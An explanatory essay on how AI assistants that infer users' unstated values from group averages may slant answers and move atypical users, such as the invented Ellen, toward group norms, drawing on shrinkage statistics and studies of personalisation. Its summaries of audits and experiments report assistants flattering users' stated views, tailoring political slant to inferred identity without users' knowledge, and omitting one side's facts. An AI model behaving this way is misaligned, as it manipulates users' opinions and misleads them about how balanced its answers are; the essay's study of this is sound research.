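# How AI answers based on inferred values may move users toward the norms of their group

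## What does it mean for an AI assistant to fill in a user's values?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can adapt their answers to a user's preferred tone or length, and also to the user's values, meaning what the user thinks is right, fair or important. Users seldom state their values in full, so an assistant designed to respect them has to estimate most of them from limited evidence, such as a few set-up questions, past conversations, or what similar people tend to think. *Imputed values* are values that a system attributes to a user who has not stated them. Together with any values the user did state, they make up a *value profile*, the system's working description of what the user cares about.

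Answers fitted to such a profile might change the user. Suppose the system fills in the missing entries with a group's average, and answers based on those entries shift the user's views slightly toward that average. The profile then looks more accurate than it was when the system created it.

### An invented user

Ellen, a fictional user, installs an assistant that asks five questions before it starts. She replies that she leans Republican and thinks abortion should be illegal in most cases, the government should deport undocumented immigrants, it is very important for the United States to have a culture based in Christian beliefs, and taxes and public spending should be lower. Many real people would give similar answers. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorts American adults into nine groups by their political values. In one group, Faith First Conservatives, 83%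 would make abortion illegal in all or most cases, 82% give Ellen's answer on Christian culture, and a clear majority favour deportation.

Nobody asks Ellen about the death penalty. She opposes it, as she does abortion, because she does not think anyone has the right to take a life.

Her party is the obvious basis for a guess if the system has to fill that gap. In July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, 84% of Republicans and Republican leaners favoured the death penalty and 15% opposed it. Among the conservatives in that group, 87% favoured it and 12% opposed it. The best available guess is therefore that Ellen supports the death penalty, but that guess is wrong. She is an *atypical member*, someone who belongs to a group but differs from its *group norm* on the question at hand. "Norm" here means only the average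 or most common position, not one that members ought to hold.

Some months later her state is about to vote on abolishing the death penalty, and Ellen asks the assistant how she should think about it. An answer fitted to her profile might start with the families of victims, move on to retribution as a kind of justice and then deterrence, and mention wrongful convictions only briefly near the end. Every sentence could be accurate. The answer's *slant*, the degree to which it favours one side of a disputed question, would come from the order and emphasis. Such an answer would not even suit the group especially well, since 60% of Republicans in the Pew survey saw some risk of executing an innocent person and 43% did not think the death penalty deters serious crime.

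People like Ellen are common. Kiley and colleagues report that most Americans in both party coalitions are neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative, and that roughly 15% of Republicans and Republican leaners hold values that put them in a group left of centre. As a rough illustration, suppose 84% of a group's members matched its norm on each of ten questions. If their answers were independent, only about 17% would match the norm on all ten. Real answers are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but the correlation would have to be strong for most members to match on all ten.

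### Four links

Four things have to happen before that answer about the death penalty can make Ellen more typical and her profile more accurate.

The system has to *impute* a value, which means filling in one that Ellen never stated. Working systems already do this for less weighty preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a new user five questions and then predicts a complete profile, including preferences it never asked about. It can do this because preferences are correlated. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The preferences in the paper concern how to write an answer, not politics, and the users were simulated, but assigning Ellen a view on executions takes the same inferential step.

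The next step is *tailoring*, which means changing the content, emphasis or framing of an answer to fit the profile. In Bose and colleagues' system, this is a separate stage in which a language model writes the answer using the predicted profile and the user's question. A guess about Ellen can then have the same effect on the answer as something she said.

*Influence* occurs when the answer changes Ellen's opinion. This might happen because it gave three good arguments for one side and only a partial one for the other, or because the assistant addressed her as the kind of person who supports executions.

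In the last link, *re-reading*, the system updates the profile from what Ellen does afterwards, such as the follow-up questions she asks or the letter to a newspaper she wants help with. If she now writes about the death penalty in milder terms, the system counts this as support for its original guess, even though the guess helped to produce the change. This can happen only with a *refreshed profile*, which is re-estimated from later behaviour. With a *fixed profile*, which is set once at the start, Ellen could still change her mind under the profile's influence, but the system would not register it.

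*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models influence and re-reading mathematically. At each step, the user's values move part of the way toward the assistant's picture of them, and the picture moves part of the way toward the user's current values. The results come from algebra and simulation, with no data on people. The picture in the model comes from the user's own past, so the danger the paper stresses is lock-in, where people are held near their old values while the world changes. The model would need an addition to cover Ellen's case, because part of the assistant's picture of her never came from her.

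No study has yet followed real users through all four links in one experiment, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the others.

### Why designers infer at all

Asking Ellen about everything would remove the problem, but there are decent reasons not to. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used a standard 57-item values questionnaire with 959 Americans. Each item describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. The answers produce scores on 19 broad values, which don't show what someone thinks about a particular law. Long surveys also tire people. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which respondents took less care as a survey went on, which lowered the quality of the data.

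Their own system chooses which questions to ask and when to stop. Given 131 items from the World Values Survey, it stopped after about eight on average. Those answers gave 94% of the improvement in predicting a person's other answers that the full set would have given. The 94% is a share of that improvement, not the accuracy of the predictions. With a different questionnaire, on Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, the system stopped a quarter of the way through, having achieved 62.5% of the improvement.

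Users do not volunteer much about themselves. Bose and colleagues give the example of a physical therapist and a patient with no medical training who both ask how to treat lower back pain. They need quite different answers, but neither will mention their background up front. A system that guesses it correctly saves them both trouble, so imputing is not always a fault.

An AI can infer a user's values from ordinary conversation moderately well, with no effort from the user. In *AI and My Values* (2026), the value scores that a language model inferred from participants' casual chats correlated at about 0.58 with scores from questionnaires they filled out. The model was at a disadvantage on values that never came up in the chats, and Ellen's opinion on the death penalty never came up in hers.

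A designer may also miss this drawback because success is usually measured by an average, which can rise while the answers Ellen gets become worse. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that when seven language models were given demographic profiles, five of them fit human values better on average. The improvement came from pulling answers toward the centre of each group rather than from modelling individuals. Statisticians use a respectable version of this pull toward the average, called *shrinkage*, when evidence about the individual is thin.

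Xu and colleagues warn that steering a model toward a user's values may reinforce the views the user already has and reduce exposure to other views, though they did not test this. The risk for Ellen is different, because her assistant would reinforce a view she does not hold.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A *performative prediction* is a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts once people act on it. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates it with a bank loan. A scoring model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults, so the prediction turns out to be correct when someone checks it against the record.

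A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. When a hospital's model predicts that a patient will be back within weeks, staff may arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. Ellen might drift toward the view her profile attributes to her. Or she might notice the slant, take offence at the assumption and write back that she is against executions, so that the wrong guess leads to its own correction. Which happens more often depends on how people react, and can't be worked out from the definition.

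This idea is much older than machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces it through twentieth-century social scientists such as Merton, Morgenstern and Simon, who wondered whether anyone could predict social events if the predictions altered them. Perdomo proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect events, but shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. If Ellen supports the death penalty a year from now, the entry in her profile will be correct, but we won't be able to tell from that whether the system had understood her or had moved her toward that view.

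### Three effects that look similar

A second invented user, Marcus, is a liberal Democrat who favours the death penalty, as 38% of liberal Democrats did in the Pew survey. The norm in his group is to oppose it.

Language models tend to agree with opinions that users state, which researchers call sycophancy. If Ellen had written that she opposed executions, a sycophantic assistant would have given her arguments against them and pushed her further from her group, whereas an assistant working from imputed values pushes her toward it. For a typical conservative, the two mechanisms produce the same answer, so only cases like Ellen's and Marcus's distinguish them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) discusses the case where the user states no opinion, which it calls "implicit personalization". The model infers the user's background from hints in the prompt and changes its response,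 possibly without the user knowing.

An assistant could also argue everyone toward one position. That would move Ellen and Marcus in the same direction, whereas answers based on imputed values would move Ellen toward support and Marcus toward opposition. Much of the evidence that AI can change minds concerns persuasion toward a chosen conclusion. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and others in which short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. Such results make it plausible that slanted answers influence users, but they don't show what happens when the slant comes from a guess about the reader.

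The remaining possibility is that all users drift toward one default style because they all read similar prose with the same considerations. This would bring Ellen's group and Marcus's group closer together. Imputed values would instead make each group more uniform while leaving the gap between the groups unchanged or widening it.

Measuring an assistant's average political lean will not separate these effects. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that an assistant has no fixed ideological position to measure, since its political behaviour varies with the user, the topic and the software release. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) hints that an average could mislead. Among the models in its main experiment, Mistral diverged least under feedback from politically different audiences but responded most strongly to cues about the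 individual user's identity.

### Schneider's "intellectual leveling"

Susan Schneider, who directs the Center for the Future of Mind, AI, and Society at Florida Atlantic University, describes a similar loop in her Nautilus essay *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025). Schneider argues that chatbots can infer a user's personality from chat history; GPT-4 gave accurate results for her on several standard personality tests without asking her the test questions. They then adjust their tone, complexity and content to suit the user. This leads people with similar personalities and histories who ask similar questions to similar conclusions, though each has the impression of having reached them alone. She compares these people to marbles that start at different points on a hilly surface and roll down into the same basin, which researchers who study complex systems call a basin of attraction. She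 calls the resulting loss of variety "intellectual leveling."

Schneider also describes a feedback loop, but one that depends on training new models. People post ideas they got from chatbots, the posts become training data for later models, and new users then chat with those models. Ellen's loop runs through her own profile and would work even if nobody retrained the model.

The essay's evidence is chat transcripts that worried users emailed to Schneider, many of them about whether chatbots are conscious. She acknowledges that confirmation bias is possible and introduces the general claim with "I suspect". The basin is an analogy that describes what convergence would look like, but it gives no independent reason to think that conversations converge that way. Schneider does not measure anyone's views before and after the conversations, or compare users who have similar personalities with users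 who have different ones. That comparison matters because chatbots might lead everyone who brings up machine consciousness to similar conclusions, whatever their personality, and she would then receive the same transcripts.

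## Why does a profile built from a few answers lean toward the group average?

The lean follows from ordinary statistics, as an invented example can show. Suppose a designer wants the assistant to place each user on a scale from lenient to severe on crime and punishment. Zero is the average position in the user's group, and one unit is the standard deviation within the group, so roughly two-thirds of members lie between −1 and 1. The *within-group variance*, which measures how much members differ from each other, is then 1.

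Before a user has answered anything, the best guess is the group average, 0. The error of this guess has a variance of 1, because that is the variance among the group's members.

The user's answers supply another guess. Each answer is only a rough guide because it also reflects the question's wording, the user's mood and details of the issue. Suppose, for illustration, that this noise has a variance of 4 per answer. Averaging n answers cancels some of the noise and reduces the variance to 4/n, which is 0.8 for five answers.

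To combine two independent guesses with the smallest expected error, weight each by one over its variance. The group average gets a weight of 1 and the answers get n/4. As a share of the total, the weight on the answers is

w = (n/4) / (1 + n/4) = 1 / (1 + 4/n)

and the estimate is w times the average of the user's answers, plus (1 − w) times the group average. One answer gives w = 0.20, five give 0.56 and twenty give 0.83. (How large n gets depends partly on how much users choose to tell the assistant.) A user who is really two standard deviations from her group's mean will be placed, on average, 1.11 away after five answers and 1.67 away after twenty.

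This is the shrinkage mentioned earlier, and it reduces error on average. After five answers, the expected squared error is 0.80 if the system takes the answers at face value and 0.44 if it shrinks them toward the group average. But for the user two standard deviations from that average, shrinkage raises the expected squared error from 0.80 to 1.04. It raises the expected error for anyone more than about 1.67 standard deviations from the average, which is about 9% of members if positions follow a bell curve.

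Shrunken estimates also vary less than people do. Across the group, the average of n answers has a variance of 1 + 4/n, where 1 comes from real differences between people and 4/n from noise. This sum equals 1/w. Multiplying every average by w multiplies the variance by w², so the shrunken estimates have a variance of w. After five answers, the profiles have 0.56 of the variance of the people they describe. So far, only the profiles have moved closer together, since nobody has changed their mind.

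The estimates are still calibrated. Users whom the system places at 1.11 have true values that average 1.11, with some further from the group average and some closer to it. The problem appears only when we group users by their true values instead of their estimates. The system places most users whose true value is 2 too close to the group average.

Working systems pull profiles toward the average on purpose. Xu and colleagues built theirs to start from the population average and to limit how far a user's answers can move the profile, so that a handful of answers would not have too much influence. When they tried the system on a new questionnaire, they also pulled every profile toward the mean profile by a factor they had tuned on separate respondents. This average covers the whole training population, but the arithmetic would be the same for the average of a party or an age group. Their system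 calculates how uncertain each profile is and uses this to decide what to ask next, but ignores the uncertainty when it steers the language model. For multiple-choice answers, the push has the same strength for every user, so a profile based on two answers steers the model as strongly as one based on a hundred.

### Questions that nobody asked

Ellen's five answers did not cover the death penalty, which makes the estimate of her view on it much worse. The system has to infer that view from her answers, using the correlation r between general severity and views on the death penalty within her group. The best estimate of her view is r times the estimate of her severity.

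With r = 0.5 and five answers, the imputed views have a variance of r²w, or 0.14, compared with 1 for the real views. If a member's real view on the unasked question is two standard deviations from the norm, the imputed view is only 0.28 standard deviations from it. More answers to the other questions push w toward 1 but don't change r, so even with unlimited answers, this member's imputed view would be only 0.5 standard deviations from the norm.

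The correlation also comes from other people. Conservative answers tend to go with support for the death penalty, so each one Ellen gives counts as a little more evidence that she supports it. But she opposes abortion and executions on the same principle, and more questions of the same sort would only strengthen the wrong guess.

A profile also loses information if it has to record a single answer. Writing "supports" in every Republican's profile, instead of "84% likely to support", leaves out the other 16% and removes all variation between those profiles on that question.

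*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a language model predicts a person's answers on topics the person's profile covers and on topics it leaves out. The study used 480 respondents from 12 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values. One model summarised each person's answers by topic, and another used the summaries to fill in the questionnaire again. It matched the person's leaning on 90.78% of questions. This mostly tests whether the summaries preserved the answers, because they covered the same questions. When the researchers removed one topic from the profile and asked about that topic, the figure fell to 57.4%.

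The effect of demographics in the same experiment fits the formula, with group information mattering more when individual evidence is missing. Leaving demographics out barely changed accuracy when the profile covered the topic (90.54%), but lowered it to 54.8% when the topic was missing. Accuracy on missing topics also ranged from 71.2% on security to 42.2% on an index that contrasts material security with self-expression, and it was higher where people in a country largely agreed. We would expect this if many of the correct guesses were simply the common answer. Wang and colleagues compared their method with other ways of writing a profile, but not with simply looking up common answers, so the share of such guesses is unknown.

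Much of this problem remains even with a very long questionnaire. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new ones as that person's "digital twin". The people answered the same new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the model had only 14 demographic facts and 0.08 when it had no information about the person. The full twins' answers were about as close to the people's as those of the demographic twins (0.748 against 0.746, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629). The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

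In the invented example, 500 answers would give w = 0.99, so noise in the answers can't be the main problem here. Either the old questions had little to do with the new ones, or the model used the answers poorly, and the study doesn't show which.

### Seven models and 1,000 respondents

Nobody programs a general-purpose chatbot with the formula for w, but *Alignment by Stereotyping* tests whether such models lean toward the group anyway. The researchers took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of eleven topics. Seven language models answered those questions under three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the respondent. In the second, it had a profile listing age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it had a chat of up to five turns about careers or investments that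 mentioned the same facts in passing.

The main measure is what the researchers call the homogenization rate. For each demographic group, such as people with a given level of education, they defined the group's centre as the median human answer to every question. They then measured how far each respondent's own 55 answers and the model's answers for that respondent lay from that centre. The rate is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers were nearer the centre than their own, averaged over the six attributes. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another real person in the same group, which were nearer the centre about 50% of the time.

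With a demographic profile, GPT-5.1 scored 80.8%. With the chats it scored 32.4%.

| Model | Match with no information | Match with demographic profile | Homogenization rate, profile | Homogenization rate, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
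| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

For the "match" columns, the researchers correlated the model's answers with each respondent's own across the 55 questions. A model can score well on this by giving everyone the same answers, because nearly everyone rates certain things high and others low. GPT-5.1 reached 0.584 without any information about the respondents, and the profile added only 0.029. Peng and colleagues correlated across people, one question at a time, so predicting what people in general think doesn't raise the score. This is one reason their figures look so much worse.

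Three models did not fit the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B stayed further from the group centres than real people do, and the profile slightly lowered its match. Qwen2.5-7B moved toward the centres although the profile made its answers less accurate. QwQ-32B had a rate above 50%, but its answers within each group varied slightly more than people's, with a standard deviation 1.04 times the human one. For the other six models, the ratio was between 0.49 and 0.75.

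The researchers also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to test whether the closeness depended on the real groups. It did for all six attributes in five models, including QwQ-32B, but for only three attributes in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What a perfect guesser would score

A predictor might have exact data on how opinion is distributed in every group, but only demographic facts about each person. To keep its errors small, it would give everyone in a group answers close to that group's average. Those answers would lie near the centre, and the homogenization rate would be close to 100%.

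The 50% baseline comes from assigning each respondent the answers of a random member of the same group, which is a bad way to guess. In the invented example, guessing the average gives a squared error of 1, while guessing a random member's position gives 2. A rate of 50% is a sensible target for simulating a varied population, but the wrong one for guessing a single user's views from demographics. GPT-5.1's rate of 80.8% does not by itself show that the model treated anyone worse than the evidence allowed.

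A low rate is no better evidence that a model understands the individual, because random answers also land far from the group centre. The researchers interpret Llama-3.1-8B's 28% as close to noise.

The chat results have the same weakness. GPT-5 wrote the users' side of the chats from the demographic facts alone, so it made up everything else in them, including any values the users expressed. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group centre, but they could have moved toward the actual respondent only by luck. Its match fell to 0.539 after the career chats and 0.574 after the investment chats, both lower than with no information. In a check on 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the group centres, but the check didn't measure how far their answers were from what those users believed.

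The instructions also differed. The prompt with the profile told the model to tailor its answer to the user's situation, while the prompt with the chat told it to adopt the user's perspective. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports that three of four models came closest to real survey answers, at the country level, when researchers asked for a prediction instead of role play or a personalised answer. Some of the gap between 80.8% and 32.4% may therefore come from the instructions rather than the use of chats.

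The study's shuffling test shows that the models use demographics, but a perfect guesser would use them too. The distance between groups is better evidence that the models' lean toward the group goes beyond good guessing. A perfect guesser would get this distance right, but five of the seven models overstated it, by between 3% and 77%. GPT-5.1 understated it by 5%. Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy by staying close to the group, whereas shrinkage is meant to improve accuracy.

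A small side experiment is harder to interpret. When the researchers added statements drawn from each person's own survey answers to the demographic profile, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The rise could be a bad sign, because evidence about individuals should spread the estimates out. It could also mean that the model made fewer wild errors, which would also put its answers nearer the centre more often. The researchers didn't report whether the answers suited the respondents better.

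*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Meta's Llama family, with a lookup table built from real survey data. The table predicts the most common answer among people with the same demographics, or among a broader group when too few people match. In a survey of American social attitudes, the best model tied with the table at 58.9% accuracy. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right and the models between 17.0% and 24.9%. When the models were asked for a probability for each option, so that they could express doubt, all four put less probability on people's true answers than the table did in both surveys, as measured by a standard score for such forecasts.

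Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, and for up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. This contrast overstates the models' error, because even a perfect guesser that had to name one answer per person would give everyone in a group the same one, and group membership would then explain all the variation. Comparing probabilities is fairer. By that measure, group membership typically explained 3 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's, excluding the smallest model, which often failed to give usable probabilities.

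Language models thus appear to place individuals near the centre of their group, which is a reasonable guess when there is little evidence. Many also appear to make the separate mistake of placing that centre too far from other groups. Ellen's profile could therefore lean toward a version of the Republican norm that is more uniform and more extreme than real Republicans are. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies. Chen and colleagues found no sign that larger models exaggerated less, but neither study shows how the assistants of late 2026 behave.

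### What evidence about the individual adds

If the lean comes from having too little evidence about a person, better evidence should reduce it. Early results showed only small gains in accuracy. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, found that GPT-4o correctly predicted 60.3% of people's answers from demographics, 60.6% from 50 of their own statements and 63.5% from 200. Copying the majority answer among the survey respondents who had answered most like each person gave 73.7%, so the data contained useful information that GPT-4o was not using.

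Later systems do better with evidence about the person. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* compares several ways of telling a model about a user before it gives advice on a dilemma. Another model rated which values each answer expressed, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the user's own ranking from the 57-item questionnaire. The correlation was 0.131 with no information about the user and 0.133 with age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity. It was 0.292 with the full measured profile and 0.372 when the model was told only the values that mattered most to that user in that dilemma. Adding extra training for each value raised it to 0.522.

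Two features of the design make these numbers look better than they would for Ellen. The 152 test profiles were chosen to be as different from each other as possible, which probably makes group-based guesses look worse than they would with ordinary users. The profiles were also measured rather than inferred, so the experiment shows what an assistant gains from having a long questionnaire on file, which most assistants don't have.

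An answer helps more when it is closely related to the question being predicted. In Xu and colleagues' tests, about 130 answers from the World Values Survey improved predictions of the same person's other answers by 8.7 percentage points, compared with using a stranger's profile. Eighteen answers about whether the world is safe, meaningful and so on improved predictions of opinions on medicine, science and risk by only 2.0 points.

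The gains do not go to everyone, either. On that second questionnaire, steering the model toward a person's inferred values made it 3.7 points less accurate where the person held the majority view, but more accurate overall because it gained more where the person held a minority view. Evidence about individuals helps people like Ellen but can make the model less accurate for typical members, whom the average already described well. When designers shrink profiles further toward the average, they favor typical members over people like Ellen.

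In the broadest comparison, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to predict how people would rate toxic comments, moral dilemmas, political statements and other material, given different descriptions of the rater. A person's own past ratings gave the best predictions. In the four larger datasets, a short value profile that another model wrote from those ratings kept more than 70% of their useful information. Demographics usually added little.

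The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where demographics predicted better than the written profiles did, mainly because political affiliation is so informative. Sorensen and colleagues also grouped the raters into types by which of a set of sample profiles fitted them best. On the political survey, eight types predicted about as well as a separate profile for each person. The types largely followed ideology, although the system was never given anyone's ideology. A designer who deleted Ellen's party from her profile and relied on her answers alone might still produce a description of conservatives in general.

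## Do assistants already fit their answers to the values they infer?

ChatGPT's answers about politics lean slightly toward the party of the person asking. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy measured this just before the November 2026 US midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions through the user's own account and recorded the replies. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

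The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so the researchers needed two answers per setting to measure that variation. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

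With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, a small effect (p < 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a shift this large less than one time in twenty). Turning memory on brought the answer closer to the user's party by a point or more in 19% of comparisons and moved it at least that far in the other direction in 14%. Much of that movement must be ordinary variation between answers, but the larger share of shifts toward the user's party is a sign of tailoring. Democrats' answers moved by 0.11 standard deviations and Republicans' by 0.08, though the Republican shift was not statistically significant on its own.

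The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory didn't change the political lean of the sites ChatGPT cited or its tone about the candidates, so the researchers think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. Ellen's imagined answer on the death penalty was slanted in the same way.

If an AI judge leans left, it should do so for answers with and without memory, so comparing the two removes most of that lean. A judge could still go wrong if a personalised answer mentioned the user's church or trade union and the judge treated that detail as partisan. No judge is needed to count which candidate an answer names first. With memory, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% for Democratic users and from 59% to 56% for Republican users. The fall for Republican users could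 easily be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that their answers moved toward their party.

Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. Answers shifted toward the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations (p = .07), just short of the usual significance threshold. This is close to the earlier estimate of 0.10, although the researchers call the pull weaker. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between the two estimates is too small to interpret. ChatGPT picked a candidate more often than before when asked whom people should have voted for, in 34 of 616 answers. Memory does not explain the increase, since 17 of those answers came with it on and 17 with it off. The researchers call both audits' results preliminary.

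### Stated or guessed?

The audits are evidence that ChatGPT tailored its answers, but they don't show whether it tailored them to values it inferred from what users said rather than values they had stated. The researchers never gave ChatGPT the participants' party preferences, but participants may have already revealed them in their own chats. A user who has complained to it about a Republican senator has more or less stated a view, whereas a system might infer one from questions about grant applications and vegetarian recipes. Turning memory off removes both kinds of information.

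At the end of each session, participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from past conversations. ChatGPT reported political conversations in the histories of 41% of users in the first audit and 50% in the second. A shift in its answers to the other participants would be much better evidence that it guesses users' values.

The audits also compared the slant of the answers with the user's party, not with the user's opinion on the question. If memory made the answers Ellen gets more favourable to executions, the audits would record a shift toward her party's side, even though the answers had moved away from her own view.

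The audits may also underestimate how much assistants tailor their answers. Even with memory off, a model can often access the user's name and rough location, so the answers used for comparison may also have been personalised. A cleaner test would control what information the assistant has about the user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) does this by comparing a memory that the user is a Republican with one that the user is a real estate broker, a job that leans Republican.

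### Answers to a label

Controlled experiments don't use real accounts, but they can separate the effect of who the user is from the effect of what the user has said. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items, each with evidence for a left-leaning and a right-leaning view. In one condition, the prompt described the user as a member of one of nine groups from Pew's 2021 political typology, which predates the version that includes Faith First Conservatives. In another, the user argued for one side of the issue and revealed nothing else. Three AI judges scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

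All 13 models moved toward the position they associated with the group described, so they were doing more than agreeing with stated opinions. The most responsive, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved by up to 9 points for right-leaning groups and 7 for left-leaning ones.

Across the 13 models, those that responded most to group descriptions tended to respond least to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi-K2.5 moved against the user's stated opinion when it knew nothing else about the user. A developer who tested it only for sycophancy toward stated opinions would think it fairly safe and miss how strongly it responds to group membership.

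Fu and colleagues also tried combinations that resemble Ellen's case, such as a user described as a Committed Conservative who argues for a left-leaning position. Most models followed the user's argument. Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B instead moved 6.9 and 6.8 points to the right, as if they gave the group more weight than the user's own words. The judges agreed with each other less when a prompt contained both kinds of information, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

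Slants based on identity were also harder to spot. The judges found that 18% of answers treated one side as the only defensible one when the model knew nothing about the user, compared with 30% when it knew the user's group and 38% when it knew the user's opinion. The share of answers that left out one side's facts was 9%, 20% and 28% in the same three cases. Users who haven't expressed an opinion may have little reason to suspect that the model fitted its answer to an opinion it inferred.

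The set-up made tailoring more likely than in ordinary use. The model received a summary of the group's demographics and politics, and its prompt specified that it was writing for this user. This probably partly explains why the shifts were several points on a 20-point scale, while the shift in the Princeton audits was small. In a real account, a clue about someone's politics may be one detail among years of unrelated material.

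Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, reduced the description of the user to one sentence. At the University of Campinas in Brazil, they had 21 models rate their agreement with 112 statements about Brazilian politics, arranged in 56 opposing pairs. Each model was tested with no information about the user, with a sentence saying that the user identified with the left, and with a sentence saying that the user identified with the right. All 21 moved toward the user's side, and most went from favouring the left-wing statements overall to favouring the right-wing ones when the user was on the right. The user had said nothing about any of the 112 statements, so the models had to infer the user's views on them.

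The shifts were largest on the economy and public security, and smallest on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. Model size did not predict them. Llama-3.1-8B shifted least in the ranking by Soares and colleagues, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was, so it agreed with both sides in at least four out of five pairs of opposing statements. Its low score doesn't show that it answers independently of the user, because its answers had little room to shift.

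Each model had to reply with one of five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This format makes the results easy to compare, but doesn't show what the models would write in an ordinary answer. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), an article published by the study's funder, says the models' responses omit facts that conflict with the user's views. The experiment can't support that claim, because the responses contained no facts.

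*AI Pandering* (2026) studied conversations, which come closer to ordinary use. Language models played users with various political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's starting viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations, and they expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Much of this could be ordinary sycophancy, since the simulated users had viewpoints on these topics. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users with different outlooks, which is harder to explain as agreement with something the user said.

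### From abortion and guns to border security

The ChatGPT test in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* gives the clearest examples of an assistant using a person's views on some subjects to shape its advice on others. The researchers, Pelin Karadal and Dilara Keküllüoğlu, gave new ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They either typed the opinions into the settings or discussed them with ChatGPT until it stored them in memory. Then they asked eight questions about other subjects.

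Asked how to improve America, ChatGPT with the Republican opinions in its settings recommended securing the border and admitting immigrants on merit. With the Democratic opinions, it recommended clean energy and automatic voter registration. Nobody had mentioned immigration, energy or voting. Asked how to improve the world, the Republican version suggested church programmes and enforcing immigration laws. An assistant that recommends border security based on opinions about abortion and guns could similarly base an answer about the death penalty on Ellen's views on abortion.

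Answers to other questions differed little. ChatGPT described the effects of climate change in much the same way to everyone and gave everyone similar lists of scientific news. All versions said voter registration was necessary, though the Republican version emphasized checking identity more.

The study is small, and its measure of similarity only partly supports the pattern. The researchers asked most questions once per version and compared the answers by reading them. They also calculated word overlap, the share of all the different words in two answers that appear in both. The average overlap was 0.23 between the two Republican versions, one using settings and the other memory, and 0.24 between Republican and Democratic versions made by the same method. If the opinions had shaped the answers consistently, the two Republican versions should have been more alike than the Republican and Democratic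 ones. The two Democratic versions were more alike (0.30), but they were just as similar to the answers of an account with no opinions. Word overlap is a crude measure because two answers can make the same point in different words. Still, the examples above would be more convincing if ChatGPT had produced them repeatedly.

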